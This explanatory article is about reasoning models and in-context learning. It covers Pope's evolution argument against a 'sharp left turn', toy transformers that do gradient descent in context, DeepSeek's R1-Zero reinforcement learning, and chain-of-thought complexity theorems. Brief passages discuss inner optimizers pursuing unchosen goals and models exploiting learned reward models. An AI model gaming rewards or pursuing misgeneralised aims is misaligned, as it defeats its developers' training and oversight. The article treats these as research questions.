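# Reasoning models, test-time compute and the strength of in-context learners

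## Why in-context learners were thought to be weak

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by repeatedly producing the next token (on average about three quarters of an English word) and adding it to the passage. The strongest current models are reasoning models, which developers have trained, by rewarding successful attempts, to write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. In this intermediate text, a model can lay out steps, try an approach, find a mistake and try another approach. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task.

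A model can improve its answer as it works, even though its weights stay fixed. The strength of this improvement matters to people who study AI risk because they have long worried that a powerful optimizer could form inside a trained model and pursue goals nobody chose. Around 2023, several writers argued that in-context learning, the learning a model does while it reads and writes, is too weak to be such an optimizer. They drew partly on evolutionary history and partly on experiments with very small networks.

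### Weights, context and in-context learning

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model. Training sets them, and they don't change in ordinary use. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment: instructions, its own earlier output and any results from tools. To produce one token, the network runs the context through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass.

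If a prompt contains the pairs "lamp → pmal", "river → revir" and "stone → enots", and ends with "candle →", a capable model writes "eldnac". Only the examples in the context make it reverse the word. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context, with the weights unchanged. Tom Brown and colleagues, who presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020, first defined the term. *Nested Learning* (2025) restates their definition as a model using what it learned in training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone.

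If the same model is given "candle →" in a fresh conversation, it no longer reverses the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the forgetfulness of in-context learning, because nothing the model picks up in one call carries over to the next. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers* (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models), similarly distinguish permanent changes to the weights from short-lived changes in the activations, the numbers computed during a forward pass. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does count as learning mathematically, but stresses how much the model relies on prior knowledge. In the word-reversal prompt, for example, the model had already learned what reversing a word is, and three pairs were enough to pick out that operation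 from all the others it could have applied.

An optimizer is a process that keeps improving something against a measure. Training is one, and it usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Training is called the outer optimizer because it changes the model from outside. An inner optimizer is any improving process that the trained model itself carries out. For example, a model performs within-context optimization when it drafts a proof, finds a gap and repairs it in a single run with fixed weights. The dispute is over how much such a process can achieve.

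### Pope's argument from evolution

Much of the worry about inner optimizers rests on an analogy with human evolution. Slow genetic evolution produced brains that learn quickly, and human abilities then grew far faster than genes could have changed. Some writers on AI risk expect training to repeat this pattern, with gradient descent building an inner learner whose abilities quickly exceed any that gradient descent could have put in directly. They call this a sharp left turn, and they expect the methods that kept the system safe to fail at about the same time.

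In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argued that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%, but his argument does not depend on that estimate.

In an ordinary animal species, what each generation learns dies with it, and only a slight shift in the balance of genes carries over. Pope calculated that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one per generation. Human culture lets people pass on some of their learning. Even if only 1 part in 10,000 gets through, that amounts to 120,000 updates per generation, so culture still moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thought this estimate was conservative, since a single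 brain update probably gathers more information than a single genetic one. The comparison between the two kinds of update is an assumption, not a measurement, but it would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to undermine the argument.

On this account, the inner learner had been fast all along, and what changed was that some of its results began to accumulate instead of being thrown away. AI developers do not throw results away on that scale, because they use most of their computation to train one large model, whose weights keep what it learns. In Pope's mapping, a training run corresponds to a brain's lifetime of learning, and evolution corresponds to the search over network designs and training settings, which uses comparatively little computation. He pointed out that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's behaviour from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He also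 cited a method with an explicit inner learning loop that used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

In-context learning fares poorly in this picture. In 2023 it took a small share of the computation that went into a model, so even a perfect way of saving its results would have added a trickle to a river. (Training has changed since then, and the ratio has to be worked out afresh for reasoning models.) To get a sharp left turn for the same reasons as the human one, Pope wrote, a developer would have to do all of the following:

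1. deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own training signal makes no mention of human values;
2. give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer;
3. let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

He suggested that anyone who suspects they have built such a thing by accident look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. Read literally, this test rules out in-context learning, because no weights change during a run. The test applies to in-context learning only if changes in the activations, or in the text a model writes for itself, also count as updates.

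Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* offers a rival way to line up the two histories, pairing gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. If this pairing is right, an in-context learner is like the human brain before culture, learning quickly but losing everything at the end of each life. Pope's own mechanism then predicts a jump if the inner learner does a lot of learning for each outer update and some channel starts to preserve what it learns. His reassurance thus depends heavily on the claim that the inner learner is small.

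That claim also matters to the argument about aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, often uses contraception as his example. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who value sex for its own sake, and once they were clever enough, they found ways to have sex without reproducing. The fear is that a trained model will likewise hold aims that merely coincided with good performance in training, and will find new ways to pursue them once it can. To do so, it would have to work out plans that training never supplied. A weak inner learner is unlikely to manage that, because its abilities would mostly be those it gained through gradient descent, gradually and where developers could study them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove safety, since training can instil the wrong dispositions directly, without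 an inner optimizer. Pope himself left open a fast takeoff by other routes, such as AI systems that contribute to AI research or gather their own training data.

### Two replies

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thought the three conditions far too strict. He argued that it makes no difference whether anyone created an inner optimizer deliberately, and that supervision need only be ineffective, not absent. The factor of billions seemed arbitrary to him, because the inner process need only be better at the relevant kind of optimization. He also defended evolution as evidence, arguing that if civilization had emerged through millions of years of steady gains, and if people consciously strove for genetic fitness, observers would surely be reassured about AI, so the actual past ought to worry them somewhat. Pope answered that his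 conditions describe only a repeat by the same mechanism, and that the human jump was close to inevitable. If its probability was near 1 whether or not some general law of optimizers exists, its occurrence favours neither hypothesis. This is correct as probability theory, but the conclusion depends on Pope's account of why the human jump occurred.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, considered that account somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways besides genes to pass things on, including parental teaching, chemical signals, inherited microbes and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Monkeys have neurons that fire both when they act and when they watch another animal act, about 10% of the cells in some regions of the cortex, and Kulveit thought these allowed learning by imitation. If widening the channel between generations would have brought a huge gain,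 it is odd that no species had already done it. He suggested that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution, a new search process running across many brains at once, which may have depended more on some particular small discovery than on capacity. Pope replied that a channel already at its limit gives each generation a fixed head start, whereas a channel that keeps growing changes the rate of progress. His reply shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it was the main cause. If Kulveit's version is nearer the truth, the ratio of brain updates to genetic updates is a poor guide to whether a jump will come.

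### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Meanwhile, experiments on toy networks seemed to reveal the mechanism of in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on linear regression, the task of finding a rule y = Wx from examples. Each context held ten pairs of x and y plus a new x, and the network had to predict the missing y. W was different in every context, so the network could not memorise it and had to infer it from the pairs.

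The ordinary way to find W is to start with a guess and reduce the squared error step by step. With N examples and a step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the guess by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

A forward pass cannot store a new W in the network's weights, but an equivalent form of the same step leaves W alone and replaces each target yᵢ with yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ. With a single example, x = 2 and y = 6, a starting guess W = 0 and η = 0.1, the step raises W to 1.2. The prediction becomes 2.4, which leaves an error of 3.6. Keeping W at 0 and lowering the target from 6 to 3.6 leaves the same error. For a new input x = 3, the matching adjustment moves the prediction from 0 to 3.6, closer to the correct 9. Changing the data suits a transformer because its layers repeatedly rewrite the numbers attached to each token.

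Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer (attention is the operation that moves information between tokens) can perform this step. They then trained such a layer from scratch and found that its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. Networks with more layers behaved like more steps, with a correction that made them somewhat better than plain gradient descent. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues replaced the explicit regression training with training only to predict the next element of artificial number sequences. They again found a gradient-based learner spread over several layers.

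Training had produced an inner optimizer that nobody had programmed, but it was tiny. It took roughly one optimization step per layer, so a network with a few dozen layers could take only a few dozen steps per forward pass, all spent fitting a simple temporary model. Anyone who thought the toy result also described language models therefore had reason to think these models were weak in-context learners.

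The 2022 experiments on toy networks gave little ground for concluding that language models learn in context by gradient descent. The researchers hypothesised that language models work in a similar way, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that even if some setting of a transformer's weights can imitate gradient descent on some task, ordinary language training may not produce such weights. The toy networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas a language model trains on general text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product. The hand-built weights would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta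 released in 2023. The actual matrices are nowhere near that sparse.

Shen and colleagues also objected on behavioural grounds. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter, yet language models are known to be sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. They tested this on LLaMA-7B with eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently. On several datasets, the two methods also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was an open hypothesis. That seems right, since the results are evidence against the two being simply identical, but they may still be more loosely related.

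Even the toy case has since become less clear. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, built a small transformer that approximates the exact regression formula without step-by-step gradient descent. A network trained with a penalty that favours small weights mainly used that method. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, still treats the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. The gradient-descent account is of historical interest here because it dealt with a single forward pass over a list of worked examples, while a reasoning model does much of its work across thousands of passes, in text that it writes and then reads.

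### Four claims in one

"In-context learners are weak" bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately.

One reason in-context learners were thought to be weak is that they take too few sequential steps. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, a 2025 essay, argues that a transformer cannot loop within a forward pass because it uses each weight only once. To evaluate one idea after another, it would need a separate copy of the evaluating machinery at each depth, which gradient descent seems unlikely to build. A reader objected that a chain of thought consists of very many forward passes and looks a good deal like a loop. The author agreed that generation is a loop, but said this differs from running an optimization algorithm within a single pass. The claim can therefore be tested by checking whether writing out the steps makes problems with many dependent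 steps solvable.

A different complaint is that in-context learners gain too little from results. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made it in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He wrote that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved the longer it trained, had a similar ability, but the language models of 2023 did not, however people used the context window. Byrnes has since argued, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, that real understanding of new concepts has to be stored in the weights. The relevant evidence is whether an agent that gets feedback during a long run makes better attempts because of its earlier ones, or just makes more attempts.

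Pope claims that whatever a model achieves in context is small compared with the training that produced it. There are two ways to measure this, which may disagree: comparing the amount of computation used in context and in training, and estimating how much training it would take to match the gain a model gets from thinking longer.

Finally, in-context learners were thought to have no aims of their own. The regression networks only reduced prediction error on the pairs they were given. A model doing goal-directed search would generate options, judge them by how well they serve a goal, and change course when one fails. Shallow adaptation would only involve following patterns in the context, without judging options. Both can give the same sensible answer to an easy request, so telling them apart requires cases where the familiar approach fails, or where the prompt suggests one thing and the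 goal requires another.

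## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason at length

The regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues learned to improve a guess in context because nothing else would have solved their training problems. Language models learn mostly from finished text, which does much less to force them to learn this. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) observes that textbooks print proofs but not the thinking that led to them, so a model trained to predict textbooks is shown few false starts or recoveries.

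Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, a checker scores the results, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. One example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion weights that had only learned to continue web pages and e-books.

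### One training step

A training step begins with a problem that has a checkable answer, such as a competition question whose solution is a number. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, each with its own chain of thought. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. A simple program then compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, the program runs the code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. R1-Zero also got a reward for placing its reasoning between the required tags, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

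The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4] ≈ 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. This is the version of the standard deviation that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Dividing by three instead of four would give +1.5 and −0.5, which changes the scale but not the direction.

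Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, as *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the successful chain is 3,000 tokens long, the algorithm raises the probability of all 3,000, including any false starts. It lowers the probability of every token in the three failures, including any correct steps.

The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase ρ × A, summed over the tokens, where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 makes ρ equal to 1.1, which lifts the contribution of a token in a successful rollout from 1.73 to 1.90. The algorithm limits these changes in two ways. Once ρ has moved too far from 1 in the direction that increases ρ × A, moving it further no longer increases the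 sum. The algorithm also applies a small penalty when the model differs from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

Such a crude signal works because it adds up over many problems. The four advantages sum to zero, so a phrase that appears equally often in all four rollouts gains and loses about the same amount. A habit that appears in the success and in just one failure has a net gain of 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. A rare success gets a large advantage, such as +3.87 for one correct answer among 16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives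 more weight to problems on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but this would reduce the weight of rare successes on hard problems, which may be the most informative ones.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how a partial attempt will turn out. DeepSeek considered this prediction especially difficult for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the prediction by comparing the results of finished attempts.

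Each step of R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs and cost about $202,000 at rental prices. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) still starts from R1-Zero's 0-or-1 reward and group comparison.

### What appeared in R1-Zero

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on the easier levels and stayed there. Its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

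The average response also grew longer throughout training as the chains of thought lengthened, although no reward depended on their length. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Part of the late gain thus came from the developers' decision to raise this limit.

DeepSeek also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify", "retry" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one chain from partway through training, the model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation, then stops, writes "wait" several times and returns to the original equation to re-examine each step.

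Word counts are weak evidence about reasoning. Longer chains contain more of every kind of word, and a model can write "wait" without having found a mistake. The spike also came close to the change in maximum length, which may explain it. The accuracy figures are much stronger evidence that the chains became more useful as a whole, but they do not show which parts improved accuracy.

The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in the model's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen habits that the base model already showed occasionally. Whether it also adds new abilities is disputed.

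R1-Zero is cleaner evidence than R1 of what reinforcement learning does. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added thousands of chains rewritten in a conversational, first-person style, followed by further rounds of training. The company warns that R1's vivid tone mainly reflects this engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. R1 still adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. It tends to use fewer than 100 tokens for "1 + 1 = ?". On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

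### One stream of text

When a model tries an approach, drops it and returns to an earlier idea, it looks as if a search program were steering it. Some game-playing systems have such a program, which keeps a tree of possible moves and decides which branches to explore further. Many observers expected something similar in OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024 with few details about its training.

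Lambert was one of them. He first guessed that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step during training, and that a verifier chose among possible next steps when o1 was in use. He had changed his mind by December 2024, when he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that o1 wrote a single long chain of thought, and that the search had taken place during reinforcement learning, which explores many attempts and reinforces those that succeed.

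OpenAI had published a graph of o1's accuracy rising with test-time compute, which seemed to imply that the company could control the amount of compute directly, for example by setting the number of branches. Lambert pointed out that one could produce such a graph without that control by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. His own team had also seen phrases like "wait, let me check that" appear when it trained its Tulu 3 model on outcome rewards for longer than was useful. He still supposed that OpenAI used language models to find errors in failed chains and continue them correctly, so his new account did not rely on outcome rewards alone.

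R1-Zero showed a few weeks later that outcome reward was enough to produce this behaviour, though it did not show that OpenAI had used the same method. Whatever search R1 does takes place in a single stream of text and the forward passes that produce it. No separate program stores a tree, scores the branches or makes the model backtrack. A failed attempt stays in the context, so the model can use what went wrong when it writes the next one.

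In January 2025, about two weeks before R1-Zero appeared, Xiang and colleagues cited Lambert's post and judged it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone could produce such reasoning with the language models of the time. Their doubt was partly theoretical, but they also noted that ordinary models had already gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks without learning to reason this way.

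### Training a procedure for improvement

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in one environment, such as a particular game. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains in many environments. It spends some time in each new one, and training favours agents that adapt well during that time, so the agent learns a procedure for learning.

A reasoning model fits this description if each problem counts as a new environment. The model does not know in advance which answers the checker will accept and has to work them out. Its chain of thought is an episode in that environment, during which its weights stay fixed. Training then changes the weights, which changes the procedure the model will use on the next problem. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a search over algorithms for adapting in context. This reading supports Buckman, who pairs training with evolution, over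 Pope. But the outer optimizer grades the result of every chain of thought, which is far from the unsupervised inner process in Pope's third condition.

How much an agent explores depends heavily on which of its attempts are rewarded in training. Suppose an agent makes K attempts S₁, …, S_K at a problem q, and r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. The method RL² maximizes the expected value of r(S₁, q) + … + r(S_K, q). Early mistakes then reduce the total reward, so the agent may settle for a safe first guess instead of exploring. A variant, E-RL², maximizes only the expected value of r(S_K, q), so the agent can use all the earlier attempts to explore without losing reward. Similarly, when only the final answer of a long chain of thought is rewarded, a false start doesn't reduce the reward as long as that answer is right.

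Xiang and colleagues doubted that standard training gave a model enough room to explore. They cited an experiment by Gehring and colleagues on programming tasks. A model trained with only one try per task did worse than the original model on new tasks when both could generate many samples. Models trained with at least three tries, with test results in between, kept improving when given many more tries than they had in training. Xiang and colleagues conceded that a language model could in theory fit several attempts into a single output, since it controls its own text. R1-Zero did this, contrary to their forecast. The result still fits their framework, because DeepSeek's limit of tens of thousands of tokens gave the model the room they had thought was missing.

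The analogy is imperfect because in classical meta-reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward after each attempt and can learn from it, whereas R1-Zero gets no reward partway through a chain. The checker runs only once, at the end, so the model has to judge its earlier attempts itself, for instance by substituting a solution back into the equation. GRPO also contains no inner learning loop, so meta-reinforcement learning is an interpretation of what this training produces, not a description of the algorithm.

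### Regret over a token budget

If a chain of thought is a way of learning about one problem, a good chain should bring the model steadily closer to the answer. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a measure. They divided the chain into k stretches, z₀ to zₖ₋₁, and used the word "episode" for each stretch, not for the whole chain. Their cumulative regret is

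Δₖ = E[ Σⱼ ( J(π*ⱼ) − J(μ | x, z₀…zⱼ) ) ], with j running from 0 to k − 1.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the problem, and E is the average over the chains that the model might write for it.
- μ gives an answer based on the chain so far. In the experiments, it was the same model, interrupted and told to answer at once.
- J is the probability that an answer is correct.
- π*ⱼ is the best policy that fine-tuning the base model could produce for a budget of j episodes.

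Each term is the gap between the best possible policy's chance of success at that point and the model's. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so to compare training methods the researchers measured each model against a perfect policy that is right from the start. They also counted tokens instead of episodes. The normalized regret is the average of 1 − p(t) for t between 0 and C₀, where p(t) is the probability of a correct answer if the model stops after t tokens and C₀ is the token budget.

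Two models might both start at 20% accuracy and jump to 80% within a budget of 10,000 tokens. If one jumps after 2,000 tokens, its normalized regret is 0.32. If the other jumps after 8,000, its regret is 0.68. Both would get the same score on a benchmark that records only the final answer.

Qu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model from the R1 family on AIME and olympiad-level problems. They split each chain of thought into episodes, starting a new one wherever the model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", then cut the chain off at different points and made the model answer. In chains of 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose steadily with additional episodes. In chains of 41 to 45, additional episodes did not reliably help and sometimes reduced accuracy. On the harder questions, for the same amount of computation, it was often better to stop much earlier, sample several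 answers and take the most common one.

The flat curves may partly reflect the choice of chains, since a model is likely to write its longest ones on problems where it is stuck. The comparison with voting is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model had enough information to do better earlier and didn't use it. Some of the waste could come from the model's training, since it learned by imitating R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning stage of its own.

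Qu and colleagues blamed outcome reward, which reinforces every episode of a successful chain equally, whether or not it helped. They added a bonus for progress, measured as how much each episode changed the probability of a correct answer. In one small model, ordinary outcome training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 55.0%, while training with the bonus raised it to 55.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with outcome training and to 47.1% with the bonus. These are small gains on models that had already had similar training. Outcome training also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as training with the bonus to reach the same performance. A plain penalty on length cut the first model's accuracy to 50.8%.

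They also re-examined DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model trained first with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and then with 16,000. In the first phase, accuracy rose while the responses became shorter. A model can therefore get better at reasoning without writing longer responses, although growing length was the most visible change in R1-Zero.

### What outcome reward leaves unspecified

Outcome reward depends on whether the model succeeds, not how. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted that R1's training took no account of whether the intermediate steps were correct or on the right track. A flawed derivation that happens to end in the right number gets the same advantage as a sound one. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which a blind guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Over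 many rollouts, training should favor sound methods over guessing because they succeed more often, but a shortcut that works just as well earns the same reward.

R1-Zero's training also rewarded text that helped the model reach the answer, whether or not a person could follow it. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model without a reward for keeping to one language, its chains of thought mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward stopped this increase but made the model's programming results slightly worse.

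The reward also didn't penalize length, up to the maximum number of tokens. Xiang and colleagues cite a finding that QwQ, another early reasoning model, wrote as many as 13 solutions to "2 + 3 = ?" before answering. They suggest multiplying the reward by γ^n, where n is the number of tokens in the chain and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens would earn a reward of about 0.37 instead of 1. Further reasoning would then increase the expected reward only if it made a correct answer likely enough to offset the discount.

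The reward covers only what the checker can measure. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because the model being trained tends to find ways to exploit them over long training. When it did use one, to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit, but it gives the same reward to a model that works towards the correct answer and to one that has only picked up habits that tend to produce it.

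## What a long chain of thought adds to a single pass

R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer as its accuracy rose, and the transformer's design partly explains why longer chains help. While producing one token, a transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps that each need the previous step's result. Each time it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it can carry out that many steps again, starting from the result.

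### Layers and tokens

A transformer processes all the tokens in its context in parallel, one layer at a time. When layer 10 processes a token, it can use layer 9's results for that token and every earlier one, but it can't use layer 11's results, even for the first word of the prompt. Tang and Lu point out in *Turbo Connection* that this puts a fixed limit on the number of steps along any path information can take. A 60-layer network therefore allows about 60 dependent steps per pass, whether the prompt has ten words or a million. Wider layers allow more computation within each step but don't add steps.

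Writing tokens lets a model take more dependent steps than it has layers. Each token depends on the top layer's output and enters the next pass at the bottom, so a result that took 60 layers to reach can be available again at layer 1. With L layers and T tokens, a model can make up to about L × T dependent steps. Over the 8,793 tokens that R1 averaged on competition problems, a 60-layer network could make up to about 528,000 dependent steps, compared with 60 for an immediate answer. Real chains probably use far fewer, because many passes do little more than complete a phrase.

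With a vocabulary of 100,000, the token that one forward pass hands to the next carries at most about 17 bits, while each layer works with thousands of numbers per token. A model has to write out any result larger than that over many tokens.

Later passes can also read the numbers that the network stored in its KV cache while processing earlier tokens. A layer can read only what lower layers stored there, so the cache passes on extra information without allowing extra steps. That information can still affect accuracy. Researchers at Microsoft taught models to compress blocks of their chain of thought into short summaries and erase the originals. Traces of the erased blocks survived in the cache, and accuracy dropped significantly without them.

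A chain of thought can also vary in length, from two lines to twenty pages, whereas a single pass goes through the same layers for "1 + 1" as for an olympiad problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what earlier steps found.

### Five cups in a row

Suppose five cups stand in a row, in the order ABCDE, and someone reads out a list of moves. The first move swaps the two leftmost cups, and the second takes the last cup and puts it at the front. The third and fourth repeat these two. Writing the row after each move gives:

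1. BACDE
2. EBACD
3. BEACD
4. DBEAC

Each line depends only on the previous line and one move, so a list of 1,000 moves is no harder per line than a list of four. A model that must name the first cup immediately has to work through all the moves inside its layers.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to compose lists of permutations, or reorderings, of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was usually around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. When the networks wrote out the partial result after each permutation, even shallow ones could solve the task.

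Partial results also give a network more to learn from, so the improvement might have come from richer training data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same partial results without reading them back. On the tasks that are hard to do in parallel, these networks always did worse than those with a chain of thought, and much worse when they had few layers. Reading the results back therefore mattered most. This fits an earlier finding by other researchers that a model told to write a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots took up as many tokens as a worked solution but contained no intermediate results.

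The cup task has a shortcut. Moves 1 and 2 can be combined into a single move that turns ABCDE into EBACD. Applying that combined move again gives the right answer, DBEAC, in half as many steps. Repeatedly combining neighbouring pairs reduces about 1,000 moves to one in ten rounds. A deep network that had learned this trick could handle a very long list of moves in one pass. The theorems about this task concern a network whose depth stays fixed while the list grows without limit.

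Other tasks have no known shortcut of this kind. One is finding the output of a logic circuit in which gates use the results of earlier gates. Li and colleagues also tested this task, and the chain of thought again made a large difference.

### The theorems

The proofs treat a transformer as a circuit of simple logic gates. According to Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, a model that answers in one pass is in effect a circuit of fixed depth, however wide it is. Such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which contains the five-cup problem. If so, every fixed-depth transformer that has to answer in one pass fails on long enough lists. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough with a chain of thought.

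Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes T intermediate steps. Their construction computes one gate per token. For example, a circuit might have inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a first gate that computes NOT x₁, and a second gate that computes the AND of x₂ and the first gate's output. The transformer looks up x₁ and writes 1. On the next pass, it looks up x₂ and the 1 it just wrote, and writes 1 again. A circuit with a million gates would take a million tokens, but each pass would still compute only one gate.

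A stricter limit has also been proved for networks that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. In a single pass, such a network cannot even tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how many steps a transformer needs for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
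|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at best; it still can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | About 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Find out whether a route exists in the one-way network |

If the number of steps can be any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient algorithm. Several of these results depend on standard conjectures, and those showing what transformers can do assume an idealized form of attention and a slight change to the network's design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.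 Feng, Zhang and colleagues had earlier proved similar results for particular kinds of problems, including arithmetic and systems of linear equations, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023).

Given these theorems, the complaint that in-context learners take too few sequential steps applies to a single pass but not to a reasoning model that can generate thousands of tokens. Such a model can write down its evaluation of one idea and then use the same layers to evaluate the next, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the machinery at each depth.

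### Whether training finds the procedure

Limits on what transformers can compute apply to every trained transformer. But a proof that some setting of the weights would solve a problem doesn't mean that training will find those weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

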